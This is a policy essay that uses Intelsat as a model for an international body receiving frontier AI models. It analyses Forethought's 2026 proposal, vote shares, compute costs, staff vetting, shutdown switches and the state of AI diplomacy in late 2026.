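President John F. Kennedy wanted an early success against the Soviet Union, which had just put the first man in space. Intelsat launched its first satellite within eight months of the interim agreement and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The American government also wanted influence in developing countries, and a shared system was better propaganda than an American one. Without a shared system, it expected the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly serving mainly rich countries. The United States had most of the votes at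 the start, so it could choose high satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. These satellites suited poorer countries and the American military because they needed simpler ground stations.

The treaty's rules on sharing inventions excluded the most sensitive technology, rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. American officials decided within a month of the 1962 satellite law not to negotiate through the United Nations, where they expected Soviet delays and demands for equal votes.

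Forethought argues that the United States has more reason to share AI than it had to share satellites, because it depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for chips and chip-making machines, but led in satellites without allied technology. That is a fair point about building models, but the two also differ in how they are used. A satellite network that no foreign country joined would have been nearly useless because Americans would have had no one abroad to call, whereas they can use an AI model even if no foreigner does. AI is also harder to share because it will matter much more to armies than communications satellites did, and because it mostly belongs to private companies, whereas the American government controlled the rockets that launched the satellites.

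A later Forethought plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), adapts Intelsat to AI in enough detail to calculate voting power. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would own the project and hire one or more companies to build its models. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that accepted limits on their own training runs, and governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

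The United States could again pass ordinary decisions alone and block everything else. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If every share carried a vote, the founders together would have 67%, so the United States would need support from all eight other founders or from later members to pass a major decision.

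Companies would get no votes for their shares, however. If they bought the full 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes. It would then have two-thirds by itself, and only the need for the founders' consent would restrain it. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits that requirement. This is probably an oversight, since the plan elsewhere gives the United States 52% of the votes, but it could leave the allies with no influence.

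The plan openly tells Washington that the project would let it "entrench its dominance in AI". It also concedes that having so few founders is unjust to most of the world's people. Countries that stayed outside but obeyed the limits could buy restricted access to models that the project chose to open, but they would not get early access. They would also get a share of the profits, as well as promises that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

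*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a simpler way to spread the benefits. Private companies would keep building the models under government rules, and people and governments worldwide would buy shares in those companies. This would require less of the US government than a new organisation would. But shareholders get a share of the profits and perhaps a vote at the annual meeting, with no right to use an unreleased model.

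The current administration would almost certainly reject terms like Intelsat's. A later one might accept something like the interim agreement if it needed allied money or chips, particularly if it held a majority of the votes at first. It would have much less reason to accept the 40% cap, because a few years of control over frontier AI could be worth more than the whole satellite industry.

### Running a model without a country

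The simplest arrangement for a receiving body would be hosted access, with cleared staff in secure offices sending requests to a developer's computers. The body could approve each office before letting it connect, as Intelsat did with ground stations. If the members wanted to keep their questions from the developer, they would need to hold and protect a copy of the weights at a site of their own. Neither arrangement would require the body to own anything as large as Intelsat's network.

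Either way, the body would need reserved computing power, because a developer short of chips will otherwise serve its paying customers first. Running 100 copies of a model, each on the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, would take 6,400 chips and cost roughly $190–320 million at the prices that Woodward and Rogoyski give for a large cluster. A medium-sized international organisation could raise that. Ten copies for each of 150 member states would take 96,000 chips and cost about $3–5 billion, which is close to the United Nations' regular budget for a year. The cheaper design implies a central staff working on behalf of the members, who would then argue over whose requests came first.

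International organisations have no security service to vet their staff. They could accept each member's own checks, as the United States did when it relied on Britain's clearance of Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union. Or they could create a joint vetting team, whose judgement members might not trust. Countries can already refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced ones in 2023. The United States could exclude people from a receiving body just as easily by denying visas, or by requiring an export licence before foreign staff could use a model on American soil.

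The rule on permitted uses would be hard to write. Intelsat's treaty let members use the satellites for specialised services "other than for military purposes". A similar rule for AI could allow the body to search a member's networks for flaws at that member's request, study an epidemic, or check compliance with an AI agreement. It could forbid work against anyone else's networks. But a flaw in common software affects every country that uses it, so the rule would have to require the body to report each flaw to the software's maker before any government could exploit it.

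Political analysis is harder still. An international body would have to analyse political events to be much help against a coup, but almost every member government would worry about what the body might conclude about them.

The body would also need protection against being cut off by the home state. The Forethought plan of 2026 would put half the project's computers outside the United States and give every founder's leaders access to switches that shut the computers down. If technically feasible, it would also split the encrypted weights among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. Six of the remaining founders could therefore still unlock the weights if the United States dropped out.

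The switches also make continued access less secure, though. They are meant to stop the United States from taking over the computers, but if any founder can use them alone, the United States can also use them to cut everyone off. Even without a quarrel, if each of the nine founders had a 1% chance per year of wrongly shutting the system down, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%. Requiring three founders to act together would make a wrongful shutdown much less likely but would slow the response to a real takeover. A receiving body that mainly wants reliable access would prefer the three-founder requirement.

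### Legitimacy, vetoes and spies

An international body with more member governments has a stronger claim to represent the people its decisions affect. Forethought accepts that a UN-led project would be more legitimate than the coalition of democracies it proposes, and more likely to include China. It still prefers the coalition because a UN project would be less feasible, would need more concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council.

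Counting member states exaggerates how much legitimacy an international body would add. If each state has one vote, the smallest two-thirds of the UN's members can outvote the rest while representing less than a tenth of the world's people. An authoritarian government's vote is also weak evidence of what its citizens want. Wide membership is still valuable because it gives more governments a chance to object, even if some of them do not represent their people, but it is weaker evidence of public consent than a law passed by an elected parliament.

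Paralysis in an international body comes mostly from vetoes rather than from the number of members. Suppose each member has an independent 95% chance of agreeing to a proposal. The chance that all of them agree is 77% with five members, 46% with 15, and 8% with 50. Under a two-thirds rule, a body of 50 would almost always approve the proposal. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for this reason, and the Soviet Union rejected his plan partly because it would have removed the veto.

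Delay can do as much harm as a refusal. Intelsat's 60-day wait was reasonable for a satellite that would work for years, but Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 after 84 days. A 60-day dispute over access would have lasted for 71% of the time that Mythos 5 was the company's newest model in that line. The members could avoid this by agreeing that the body receives every new model automatically unless a large majority votes to refuse it, so that a deadlock would leave access in place.

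Authoritarian members could use a powerful model to track opponents or write propaganda. This would be harder if a central staff used the model under the permitted-use rule than if each country had its own account. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a similar division for MAGIC, with many countries joining the moratorium and few taking part in the most advanced research. The excluded members would have to trust the others, so the body would lose some of the legitimacy it gained by admitting them.

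Adding recipients also raises the risk of a breach, as the earlier figures for the Five Eyes showed, although one hosted site with one staff is safer than 50 national copies. Some of the staff would still owe loyalty to their own governments, and democracies can abuse such a position too. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping, which damaged the inspectors' claim to neutrality.

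China's membership would be the hardest case. American and Chinese officials would each expect the other side's staff to report whatever they learned to their own government. But China is also a home state with its own developers. If the body received unreleased Chinese models on equal terms, the United States would get access it cannot obtain now, which is a better reason to take part than a general appeal to fairness. Each side would probably hold back its strongest military systems.

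### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Several international efforts on AI were under way in late 2026, but none was designed to receive models. The closest is a network of national AI institutes. Belfield listed its members in 2024 as ten countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, plus the EU's AI Office. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests. Their first, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could already download. AISI gets unreleased models under its own arrangements with developers, and joining the network does not give other members such as Kenya or South Korea the same access.

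The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a separate forum where governments discuss AI policy. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel reviews published evidence, makes no binding recommendations and can't require a developer to show it a model.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. Agreement between these two countries matters most because they have the strongest developers. Through an incident channel, each government would learn about some failures in the other country's models after they happened, but the channel would not let either government test or use the other's models.

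Prime Minister Andy Burnham made the most direct case for a common approach that same month. At the UN General Assembly he presented Britain as one of the "honest brokers" between countries, with AISI taking a leading part in AI safety, according to Business Standard. He told business leaders he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". Within days, reports emerged that the White House had asked for AISI to wait for new models, so Britain's offer to test models for other countries depended on a government that opposed the idea.

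| Body or process | Access to unreleased models in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| National institutes | Britain's and America's, for evaluation; no shared right through the network |
| UN scientific panel and policy forum | None reported |
| United States–China dialogue | None reported |
| Britain's proposed common standards | None; they would be rules, not access |

Two existing international organisations have come closer than any of these. Anthropic reportedly gave NATO access to Mythos Preview in June, presumably to defend its networks, and ENISA, which serves all 27 EU countries, was testing Mythos 5 by September. Both already had offices, staff and member governments, so Anthropic could deal with them without waiting for a new treaty, but neither is known to have a right to the next model.

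Intelsat lost business to regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001, when the United States no longer had a Cold War reason to support it. The intergovernmental organisation that remains, ITSO (2025), oversees the public-service duties of the private company that now runs the satellites.
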